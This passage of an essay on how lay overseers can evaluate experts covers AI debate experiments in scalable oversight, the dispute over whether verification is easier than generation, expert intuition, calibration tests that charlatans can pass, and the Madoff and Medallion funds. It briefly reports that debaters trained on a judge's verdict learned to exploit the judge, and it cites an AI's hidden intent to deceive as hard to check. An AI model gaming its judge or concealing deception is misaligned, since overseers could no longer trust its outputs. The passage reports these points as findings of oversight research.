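By 2025 researchers were criticizing the tests themselves. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls tasks such as school mathematics arguably unrepresentative of the difficult problems on which people will need to supervise AI. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring how much better an adviser does by telling the truth than by deceiving. A board should arguably want to know the same thing about its own procedures.

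Elasky and colleagues asked when a critic helps a judge that can see everything. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. Each judge's score was the average of how well it identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones. The table gives the change in this score, in points out of 100, when debate replaced consultancy.

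| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairs, the main benefit was that judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked far less for themselves once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable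 difference, so a board might get most of the benefit from one written objection from an independent critic, which would be much cheaper than a full debate.

A computer can confirm the answers to coding problems and puzzles. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less clear-cut questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Each of the 507 human participants judged one case, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic that the debate could correct.

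| What the human judges did | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and answered the question debated | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate and answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Heard one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate and took a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

(The p-value is the chance of a change at least this large if the procedure had no effect.)

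Carro and colleagues take this as support for debate, and the improvement in the top row is probably real. But these judges chose between two statements, so guessing would make them right half the time. The percentages in that row fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. In a group that small, 57.6 per cent is only about one and a half standard errors above guessing. The debate seems to have removed a false belief without teaching people much. The p-value of 1.0 gives no statistical support to the claim that the benefit carries over to related questions.

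Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. When the team gave the models no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9, though the drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges deliberated, minorities with the right answer gave way more often than minorities with the wrong one, even when those who were right were more confident. On diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer gave way more often.

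Debate can also be used to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which this training made a model better at mathematics, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Is checking generally easier than producing?

Debate depends on the judge finding it easier to check an argument than to produce one. In a 2022 online discussion, Christiano wrote that "verification is much, much easier than generation" in virtually every domain, and gave examples from physics, software and academic papers. His best example is computer hardware. Very few people could build a good graphics chip or a quantum computer, but anyone able to run experiments on one can find out whether it works. Another participant asked whether this would still be true if the manufacturer were trying to deceive people. Christiano thought that fake hardware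 good enough to fool people was possible but much harder to make than useful hardware, and that recognising a sound argument against it would be easier still.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had objected in the same discussion that much of an expert's skill lies in knowing what to look at. Another participant noted that Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw, and Kempe wasn't trying to fool anybody. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) extended his objection to almost everything in his house, writing that if he investigated any one item properly, he would usually find a defect he would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to remove defects that buyers don't notice.

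His best example is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which he had already argued about with Christiano. It blows hot air out of the window, and warm air from outside leaks into the house to replace it. The buyer feels a cold breeze from the machine and is satisfied.

Several commenters replied that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is easy, when Christiano had claimed only that checking something is easier than producing it. One said they could tell that a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. Another denied that Christiano thinks delegation generally works, and said that Christiano considers it hard to verify whether a potential hire is good at the job. Christiano did not reply. Wentworth responded that one property is enough to cause trouble if it is both essential and hard to check, and gave an AI system's hidden intention to deceive as an example.

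The commenters are right about what Christiano claimed, but a lay judge needs the stronger claim. If checking a merger takes a tenth of the skill needed to design one, a director with a hundredth of that skill still can't check it. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic-tank business, paid for an app to track his customers. He couldn't see that it was slow and full of bugs until he had paid for it, and even then he couldn't tell which programmer would do better.

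Debate could help the air conditioner buyer, however. He did not know to measure the temperature at the far end of the house, but he needs only a thermometer to do it, and an opposing adviser has every reason to suggest it. Debate would help much less with another of Wentworth's examples, in which a hundred employees each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. The product fails, and the employee who made the yellow connector cannot tell, even afterwards, whether he did his job properly. Finding the faulty parts would be a large and costly project of its own, and two advisers arguing in front of him would not make it cheaper.

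## When expert intuition can be checked

A debate can only test reasons that advisers can state, and some very good experts cannot state theirs. In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a one-storey house with a fire in the kitchen at the back. They sprayed it, but the water had much less effect than he expected. He began to feel that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor where they had been standing fell in. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He could not explain why he had given the order and attributed it to a sixth sense.

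Klein later questioned the lieutenant and found that he had probably noticed that the living room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and too quiet. The floor was muffling the noise from below. So the lieutenant did have reasons, but if his crew had insisted on hearing them before leaving, they would still have been inside when the floor collapsed.

We can't learn from one story how often such feelings are right. People remember the floor that fell in, but nobody records how often commanders leave a house that was safe. Other experts feel just as sure with much less reason. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives an example from the early career of Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his work on errors of judgement. He assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt that he came to know each one and could predict how they would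 do in combat. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt no less certain about individual candidates. He later called this the illusion of validity.

### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition worked, while Kahneman had spent much of his studying intuition that failed. They expected to disagree about when to trust intuition, but after several years they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. People feel about as confident in an intuition whether or not it comes from skill, so confidence is not one of the conditions.

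This rests on a view of intuition they take from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who thought it was simply recognition. A cue brings back something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. A child recognises a dog this way without being able to say how.

Chess masters meet both conditions. William Chase and Simon estimated in 1973 that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, and strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn that many. A master therefore often immediately sees a good move that a weaker player may never consider. *Intuition in chess* notes that some researchers think intuition gets too much credit. Masters also calculate, and *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* concludes that the best experts in general stand out partly because they know when to stop and think. Similarly, Klein found that fire commanders usually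 considered only one plan, ran through it in their heads, and changed or dropped it if they saw a problem.

Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was cheap, buyers would already have pushed up the price. Forecasters of distant political events have the further problem that their feedback comes late and is hard to interpret.

A field can be uncertain and still be regular. A good poker player loses many hands, but good bets make money over time, so the player can learn to recognise them. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to be good at predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease and making his own predictions come true.

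Even real experts are skilled at only part of their work. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Fire crews with decades of experience had no practice with a skyscraper whose supports had lost their heat shielding. Both the experts and the people watching them find it hard to see where the skill stops.

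Someone outside the field can ask how many similar cases the expert has handled and how soon the expert learned whether they had been right. A nurse on a busy ward may have seen hundreds of cases and learned the result within days, while a chief executive planning a takeover may have handled three and waited years for an unclear answer. Whether the field is regular is harder for an outsider to find out, and sometimes even the specialists don't know until somebody measures it.

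Kahneman and Klein still had different hunches about how often intuition fails, and different feelings about replacing it with a formula. Kahneman tends to see an organisation's resistance to a formula as an obstacle, while Klein tends to see it as a reason to doubt the formula. Their schools also use different standards for expertise. Klein's colleagues mostly compare experts with the best people in the same profession, often relying on what their peers say. Kahneman's colleagues compare them with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information. This difference matters to a board because the most admired member of a profession may still do worse than a simple calculation.

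### Clinicians, formulas and political forecasters

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing how well clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted things like academic success or whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

William Grove and colleagues published a much larger review in 2000, covering 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine.

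| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula more accurate | 63 | 46% |
| No real difference | 65 | 48% |
| Clinicians more accurate | 8 | 6% |

This result is less one-sided than Meehl's, since the clinicians did at least as well as the formulas in more than half of the studies. But a formula that only matches the clinicians is usually cheaper, and anyone can inspect it. Kahneman and Klein warn against concluding that the clinicians were incompetent. The formulas were often wrong too, because the outcomes were hard to predict from any information available. The formulas did better largely because they detected weak cues and used them consistently.

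A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg shows how much consistency matters. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then worked out, for each clinician, the weights on the 11 test scales that best reproduced that clinician's verdicts. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was modeled on.

It seems odd that a copy could beat the original, but a little arithmetic makes it less so. Suppose that a clinician's underlying rule gives the right diagnosis 75 per cent of the time. On a fifth of cases, chosen more or less at random, tiredness or distraction leads the clinician to the opposite verdict, which is right only 25 per cent of the time. The clinician's overall accuracy is

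0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65 per cent,

while a formula that follows the rule every time gets 75. An organisation with thousands of similar decisions can use this, and lenders have largely replaced the judgement of loan officers with formulas. But a formula needs a stock of similar cases, an outcome that somebody can measure, and conditions that don't change too much. A merger or a new strategy rarely offers any of them.

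The best-known evidence on political forecasts comes from Philip Tetlock, who collected predictions from 284 experts over nearly two decades and published the results in 2005. The experts predicted long-term political events no more accurately than untrained people who read newspapers. This shows only that these experts couldn't do the task, though Kahneman and Klein infer that it is impossible. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, some volunteers forecast political events consistently better than others, but mostly on questions that would be settled within about a year, which gave them the prompt feedback that long-range forecasters lack.

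### Asking the same question twice

Even when nobody knows the right answers, or nobody will know them for years, a lay judge can test whether an expert treats similar cases alike. The judge can give the expert a set of cases, then give the same cases again a few weeks later with the names changed and the order shuffled. The expert must not recognise them, since someone who remembers the first answer can repeat it.

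Consistency alone doesn't show expertise, because an adviser who rates every proposal 5 out of 10 is perfectly consistent. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), David Weiss and James Shanteau therefore combined consistency with discrimination, which is how much an expert's ratings vary from case to case. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index divides discrimination by inconsistency, so a high score means that the ratings vary much more between different cases than between repeats of the same case.

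In this invented example, three advisers rate the risk of three investment plans from 1 to 10, twice each.

| Adviser | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 9, 8 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Boris | 2, 6 | 5, 3 | 7, 7 | 6 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Clive | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 9, 8 | 28.2 | 0.17 | 169 |

Anna's averages for the three plans are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5, and her overall average is 5.5. The squared distances from the overall average are 9, 0 and 9, which add up to 18. Doubling this, because each plan has two ratings, and then dividing by 2 (one less than the number of plans) gives a discrimination of 18. Each of her six ratings is half a point from her average for that plan. The squares of those distances add up to 1.5, and dividing by the number of plans, 3, gives an inconsistency of 0.5. Her index is 18 ÷ 0.5 = 36.

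Boris gave the first plan a 2 and then a 6, so there is little reason to act on either rating. Clive has the best score by far, but he rates each plan by the thickness of its binder. His ratings reliably track a real difference between the plans, and the index can't show that this difference has nothing to do with risk.

The index has a mixed record. The 2003 paper used it to separate experts from non-experts in two studies. Weiss and Shanteau (2007) report that it did a "reasonable job" of measuring arithmetic skill, compared with measures that use the correct answers, and they found similar results for golf putting. The index did less well with pilots. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the danger in various weather scenarios. The groups' scores did not differ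 significantly, and pilots with more flying experience did not score higher. The index may have missed the pilots' expertise, or flying may teach people less about judging weather than one would hope.

The test is better at identifying bad advisers than at confirming good ones. Boris's ratings are no use to a board whatever the right answers are, but Anna's might be excellent or might follow a subtler version of Clive's rule. The test also takes time because the expert must answer the same or very similar questions repeatedly (Lee et al., 2012).

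### The forecaster who always says 50 per cent

When outcomes are known, a lay judge can compare them with the forecasts. The best-known standard is calibration, which the statistician Philip Dawid proposed for weather forecasters in 1982. A forecaster meets it if rain falls on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for the other probabilities she gives.

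Suppose that it rains on half the days in some town. Dora says 50 per cent every morning. Emil studies the sky and says either 90 or 10 per cent. After 1,000 days their records look like this:

| Days | Dora's forecast | Emil's forecast | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 90% | 450 |
| 500 | 50% | 10% | 50 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. It rained on exactly half of Dora's days, but her forecasts never help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

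A scoring rule can separate them. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one in 1950 that penalises each forecast by the square of its distance from what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Dora is always half a unit away, so her penalty is 0.25 every day. Emil's penalty is 0.01 on the nine days in ten when the likelier outcome happens and 0.81 on the tenth, which gives an average of

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

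The rule also rewards honesty. If the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster says q, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p.

The second part makes the score hard to interpret. If the weather in Dora's town were as unpredictable as a coin toss, p would be a half every day and nobody could do better than 0.25. So a lay judge who saw only Dora's score could not tell whether she was ignorant or the weather was unpredictable. The same doubt arises about an adviser who often gets company forecasts wrong and says the market is volatile.

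### Passing without knowing anything

Dora had to know that it rains on half the days, but in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes their result as showing that a charlatan with no knowledge of the weather can produce forecasts that are always calibrated.

The method depends on chance, because a forecaster with a fixed rule can fail badly. An opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50 per cent and keep it dry otherwise. So the charlatan chooses his forecasts using only a record of his past errors and a weighted coin that the opponent can't predict. Suppose it has rained slightly too often on the days when he said 40 per cent and slightly too seldom on the days when he said 50. He lets the coin choose between those two forecasts.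 If it rains, a forecast of 40 makes his record for 40 worse, while a forecast of 50 improves his record for 50. On a dry day the effects are reversed. With the right weights they nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather does, so over a long run his forecasts are calibrated to within a small margin.

A tester might respond by checking Mondays separately, or days that follow rain. Ehud Lehrer showed that a charlatan can pass many such checks at once, as did Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra in joint work. Sandroni then proved a much more general result. As *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) states it, no error-free test is immune to random charlatans. An error-free test is one that does not fail a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

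The proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a relative of the minimax rule from chess. It treats the test as a game between the charlatan and an opponent who controls the weather. If the opponent had to announce his plan first, including any coins he meant to toss, the charlatan could work out the true chance of rain each day and report it. He would pass, because the test passes anyone who reports the true chances. The theorem shows that in a finite game like this, a player who may toss coins can do equally well without hearing the other side's plan. So the charlatan can choose his forecasts at random in a way that is as likely to pass as reporting the true chances, whatever the weather.

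These theorems depend on strong assumptions. The tester judges one forecaster alone, after a fixed number of forecasts, and must be ready to pass an honest expert whatever the true probabilities are. The charlatan knows the test and has unlimited computing power. A tester who can rule out some possibilities in advance may be able to catch him. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) presents a test he cannot beat, but it requires unlimited data, which no board has.

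Few real charlatans are likely to forecast this way, but the theorems show that a forecaster who knows nothing can meet a demanding standard without anyone tampering with the record.

A tester could instead try to make the forecaster bet. Economists have looked for a contract, with payments that depend on what happens, that every informed forecaster would accept and an uninformed one would refuse. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) reports that in 2011 Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni found a related failure for simple contracts of this kind.

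### Two forecasters side by side

Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart (2008) proposed a test for two or more forecasters that checks each one's calibration separately for every combination of their forecasts. Dora passes when tested alone, but on the 500 days when she said 50 per cent and Emil said 90, it rained 90 per cent of the time, so she fails on those days and Emil passes. Feinberg and Stewart proved that in the long run a forecaster who reports the true probabilities always passes this test, whatever the others do. If such a forecaster is present, an ignorant one can pass only in a set of possible worlds that is small in a technical sense.

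In the same year, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's *Comparative Testing of Experts* used an even simpler comparison, which favours the forecaster who gave the higher probability to what happened. Suppose that over ten days, the outcome Emil thought more likely happened nine times. He gave that sequence a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, and Dora gave it 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the ratio is about 40 to 1 in Emil's favour. The paper proves that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test like this can identify which one to any desired reliability within a fixed time, unless their forecasts are nearly the same on almost every day.

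A rival can reveal that a forecaster lacks knowledge someone else has. Suppose someone secretly tosses a coin to decide whether the whole season will be wet or dry. On the first day, a forecaster who doesn't know the result should say 50 per cent, and a fair test of that forecaster alone can't count this as a mistake, because nobody else appears to know the result either. A rival who saw the coin will give a different forecast and will usually be right.

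A comparison can identify the better of two forecasters, but the better one may still be ignorant. If neither knew anything, one would probably still come out ahead for a while by luck. The comparison also requires many forecasts of the same events, so a board that hears one adviser on one merger has nothing to compare. It could ask its regular advisers for numerical forecasts of ordinary things, such as next quarter's sales or a project's finish date, and compare them with those of a rival or a simple rule like "the same as last year". After a year or two the directors would have some evidence of who forecasts better, though mostly on short-term questions.

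### When experts have to explain themselves

None of these tests requires the expert to give reasons. Many organisations do require reasons, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2021) that this can damage the expert's work. His paper builds on a 2002 lecture by another philosopher, Onora O'Neill. He argues that outsiders can't understand many of an expert's real reasons, either because assessing them takes training or because the expert can't put them into words. An expert who must satisfy outsiders therefore feels pressure to find reasons they can follow, and this pressure distorts what the expert says or does.

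In mild cases of this distortion, a doctor who acts on trained instinct may fill in the form with an invented reason that fits the official criteria, which is the kind of deception O'Neill had in mind. If the overseers can check the reason, the doctor may avoid treatments that are hard to justify. In the worst case, experts start to aim at whatever the outsiders measure. Nguyen's examples include the National Endowment for the Arts, an American funding body that politicians criticised because the plays it supported had sold too few tickets. It could have defended a play as daring or brilliant, but Congress had no way to tell whether such a judgement was sincere or a favour to a friend. If such a body began choosing plays for their ticket sales, it would no longer be using its knowledge of theatre.

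Nguyen writes that intrusive oversight forces experts "to reason like beginners". *How novice and expert anaesthetists understand expertise in anaesthesia* offers some support for the idea that experts and beginners reason differently. One novice imagined that an expert carries a very large flowchart in his head, while the experts spoke of gut feeling and a "7th sense".

But reasoning like a beginner is a loss only if the expert's intuition is better than the beginner's rule. In 128 of the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed, a mechanical rule did at least as well as the clinicians. In such fields, an overseer who made experts stick to explicit criteria might improve their decisions. Nguyen's argument is strongest where both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold, and it offers little support to a stock picker who says his reasons are too subtle to explain.

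Nguyen accepts that oversight is sometimes justified despite its drawbacks, especially when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. He also thinks checking results is less intrusive than checking reasoning. This works well for bridges, since anyone can see whether one has fallen down. In other fields, outsiders may choose the wrong result to check. Donors used to judge charities by how little they spent on administration, so charities cut staff they needed. Nguyen's partial remedy, which he takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, is to start with experts whose results anyone can see, then extend trust to the experts they rely on. You can trust the engineers because their bridges stand, then the materials scientists the engineers rely on, and so on to physicists whose work you could never assess.

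Metzen, in *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* (2025), replies that the dangers depend on what "transparency" requires. Experts may only have to disclose information, or they may also have to make it understandable, or even answer criticism as well. Having to answer criticism could make them more careful. Disclosure alone seems the easiest requirement to meet, but it has its own dangers. Metzen cites research suggesting that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may then give more biased advice, either because they feel the listener has been warned or because they exaggerate to offset the skepticism they expect. A banker who declares an interest in a deal may therefore still give directors biased advice.

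It also matters when and why people ask for reasons. Nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could often tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not say how. In a 1993 study described by Kahneman and Klein, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked the nurses about particular cases afterwards and gradually assembled a list of signs of infection. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses from a second hospital and created a programme to train new staff. Some of the signs had not yet appeared in any medical or nursing publication, and a few were the opposite of those in adults, so a nurse who had to justify each alarm from the textbook would have struggled to raise it in time.

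## Medallion and Madoff, two secret investment strategies

People who invest in a secretive fund often see its returns but get no reasons for its trades. The managers may have excellent reasons, but explaining them would let rivals copy the trades and spoil the profits. Two American managers, Renaissance Technologies and Bernard Madoff, reported returns that looked too good to be true. Renaissance really earned the returns of its Medallion fund, while Madoff made his up.

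### Medallion's returns

Jim Simons, a mathematician and former code-breaker, founded Renaissance in 1982, and its Medallion fund began trading in 1988. Medallion holds thousands of positions for short periods. Employees sign secrecy agreements, as PWL Capital (2020) notes, so outsiders can't say exactly how the fund chooses its positions. Most of the published figures on the fund come from Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019).

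Before fees, the Medallion fund earned an average of 66 per cent a year from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. After fees, the average was about 39 per cent, and the fund lost a little in 1989. From 2002, the firm took 5 per cent of the money in the fund each year and 44 per cent of the profits.

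In *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2020), the economist Bradford Cornell calculated from these figures that $100 would have grown to $398.7 million before fees, or 63.3 per cent a year compounded. No investor could have earned that, because the fund charges fees and, as The 7 Circles' *Renaissance* points out, seems to pay out large sums each year to stay the same size. But according to LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?*, even perfect timing of the stock market would have earned only 39.8 per cent a year. Medallion's returns also tended to move slightly against the market, so they were not a reward for taking the market's risks.

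Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors. Cornell found their returns "relatively mundane", according to Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*. In 2020 these funds lost money while Medallion made large gains. Anyone who bought them because of Medallion's record was relying on the results of a different method.

### Trading on a signal nobody can explain

Zuckerman describes how the firm chose its signals, the patterns in past prices that it traded on. By 1997 researchers looked for a pattern, tested whether it was too strong and consistent to be chance, and then asked whether they could explain it. More than half of the signals they were finding made no intuitive sense, but this did not rule them out. Other traders would probably have exploited an obvious pattern already, so a baffling one might last longer. The researchers did reject silly rules, such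 as buying companies whose ticker symbols start with A.

Many such patterns may be coincidences. If researchers test 10,000 worthless patterns, and each has a 1% chance of passing the test by luck, about 100 will pass. Renaissance often traded a puzzling signal with only a little money at first, while researchers looked for an explanation. If the signal was worthless, the firm could find out without losing much money, using new prices that had played no part in the signal's discovery.

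Medallion also got its results quickly. Robert Mercer, who later helped run the firm, told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75 per cent of its trades. Over 100 equal, independent bets, that edge yields 1.5 more wins than losses on average, but luck typically changes the difference by about 10 either way. Over a million such bets, the average difference is 15,000, and luck typically changes it by only about 1,000. Medallion's trades were not fully independent, so evidence of its edge built up more slowly, but still far faster than evidence about a board's decisions. Directors can also rarely test a merger with a small stake first.

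In August 2007 many funds that traded on statistical patterns lost money together, probably because some were selling similar positions in a hurry. Medallion lost about a fifth of its value within days. According to Zuckerman, some of Simons's senior colleagues wanted to trust the model, but he overruled them and cut the fund's positions, reasoning that they could buy them back later if he was wrong. Prices soon recovered, and the fund ended the year with one of its best results. Some colleagues thought he had cost them money. The rebound suggests that the model was right, but with so much borrowed money, the fund might not have survived long enough to benefit if it had kept its positions.

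By then most of the money at risk belonged to insiders. Medallion had stopped taking new outside investors in 1993 and had paid out the last of them by 2005. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* puts its trading profits since 1988 at $100 billion, mostly for employees. The firm therefore had little reason to promote a method it didn't believe in, though this doesn't prove that the signals work, since people often lose their own savings on bad ideas. Outsiders still carried some risk, because for years Medallion traded through contracts under which Deutsche Bank and Barclays would have borne any losses beyond an agreed amount.

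### The strategy Madoff described

Madoff gave outsiders more of an explanation than Simons did. He was a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange and ran a large brokerage. Much of the money he took in came through feeder funds, which collected it from investors. One of the largest, Fairfield Sentry, said he used a "split-strike conversion".

In this strategy, the manager buys shares in 40 to 50 large companies, chosen to track a stock index. He also buys put options, which pay him if the index falls below a set level, and sells call options, which require him to pay if it rises above a higher level. The money from selling the calls covers much of the cost of the puts.

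Suppose that the index starts the month at 100, the puts pay out below 95, and the calls cost him money above 105. Ignoring dividends and the price of the options, these are the possible results:

| Index at the end of the month | Shares | Puts | Calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | −15 | +10 | 0 | −5 |
| 97 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 103 | +3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| 115 | +15 | 0 | −10 | +5 |

The options prevent large losses but not small ones, so the strategy should lose money in most months when the market falls. But Fairfield Sentry reported gains in 198 of 215 months, and its worst monthly loss was 0.64 per cent, according to Sherwood News' *Madoff's marvellous returns*.

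### How outsiders found the returns impossible

Harry Markopolos worked for a Boston firm that had sold a similar product. Its marketing department wanted him to match Madoff's returns, and he couldn't. He took his doubts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, in 2000 and repeated them in a submission (2001). He could run his main checks without access to Madoff's books.

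He had the monthly returns that another feeder fund had shown its investors. The market fell in 26 of the 87 months, but Madoff reported a loss in only three. In August 1998 the market fell by 14.58 per cent and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30 per cent. A public fund called Gateway, which used a similar strategy, earned 10.27 per cent a year from 1993 to 1999, while Madoff reported 15.62 per cent.

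Markopolos also found that on 2 May 2000 all the outstanding calls on the index covered shares worth about $8 billion. He thought Madoff was managing between $3 billion and $7 billion, so Madoff would have needed between 38 and 88 per cent of those calls, and other traders would have noticed.

Markopolos considered three explanations for Madoff's returns and did not claim to have proved theft. Madoff might be extremely talented or lucky. He might be making real profits in some undisclosed way, such as front-running, which means trading ahead of orders from his brokerage's customers. Or he might be running a Ponzi scheme, in which the manager pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

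After Madoff confessed, Carole Bernard and Phelim Boyle (2009) calculated in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* what the strategy would have earned from December 1990 to October 2008, using real index prices and a standard option-pricing formula. The average return was 11.68 per cent a year, slightly more than the 10.59 per cent that Fairfield Sentry reported, but the simulated returns varied more than four times as much as the reported ones. With more realistic option prices, which make puts more expensive and calls cheaper, the average return fell by about 5 percentage points.

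Bernard and Boyle cite a calculation that Madoff's share picks would have had to beat the index by 8.5 percentage points a year to explain the returns he reported, even with the more favourable option prices. Anyone that good at picking shares would not have needed to buy so much protection against losses.

### Comparing the two records

Medallion's returns were several times higher than Madoff's, so anyone judging the funds only by the size of their returns would have suspected the wrong one. A better test is to compare how often each should have done badly.

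Medallion's returns averaged 66 per cent a year but compounded at 63.3 per cent. Returns that vary compound at less than their average, and the size of this gap implies that Medallion's annual returns typically differed from the average by about 30 percentage points. If those returns follow a bell curve, the fund would lose money in about 1.4 per cent of years. The comparison with Madoff uses Bernard and Boyle's first simulation, which was more favourable to him. If its monthly returns also follow a bell curve, his strategy should have lost more than 0.64 per cent in about 30 per cent of months.

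| | Medallion, before fees | Fairfield Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| Length of record | 31 years | 215 months |
| Average yearly return | 66% | 10.59% |
| Typical yearly variation | About 30 points | 2.45 points |
| Average divided by variation | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Bad results to expect | 0.4 losing years | About 65 months with losses above 0.64% |
| Bad results reported | None | None |

Medallion had about a 65 per cent chance of going 31 years without a losing year. Madoff's chance of avoiding so many bad months was far below one in a billion. These estimates assume that returns follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true, but no reasonable correction would close such a large gap.

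The test of Madoff's returns is stronger than the test of Medallion's. Medallion's expected losses are calculated from its own record, so the test shows only that its average, its variation and its lack of losing years are consistent with each other. Nobody outside the firm knows what its strategy should earn. Madoff described a strategy, so outsiders could test whether it could produce the returns he reported. If he had refused to describe his method at all, as Simons did, his smooth returns would still have been suspicious but much harder to rule out.

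Even so, the calculation shows only that Madoff wasn't earning those returns with that strategy. To find out whether the money existed, somebody had to check with whoever was supposed to be holding it.

### What the examiners did not check

The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps records of the shares that American brokers hold. Madoff's paperwork for 26 January 2005 showed Fairfield Sentry holding 35,682,300 shares in 14 companies. DTC's records for that day showed 90,200 in his firm's account, most of them probably belonging to his ordinary brokerage business. Someone who knew nothing about options could see that the first number is almost 400 times the second. Consultants made this comparison after the fraud had collapsed, for the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009).

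The SEC had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992. It carried out two investigations and three examinations related to his investment business but never confirmed his trades with an independent party, according to its inspector general's *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009). In 1992, staff got the Depository Trust Company's records from Madoff himself. A later team drafted a letter asking the brokers' own regulator for trading data but never sent it, because they decided the data would take too long to review. In 2005, a bank that Madoff had named replied that his account showed no transactions for the period in question, and nobody followed up.

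Investigators later asked Madoff for his DTC account number, and he gave it to them. According to the ABA Journal, he told the inspector general's office that he thought it was "the end, game over" and expected the investigators to call on Monday morning, but they did not.

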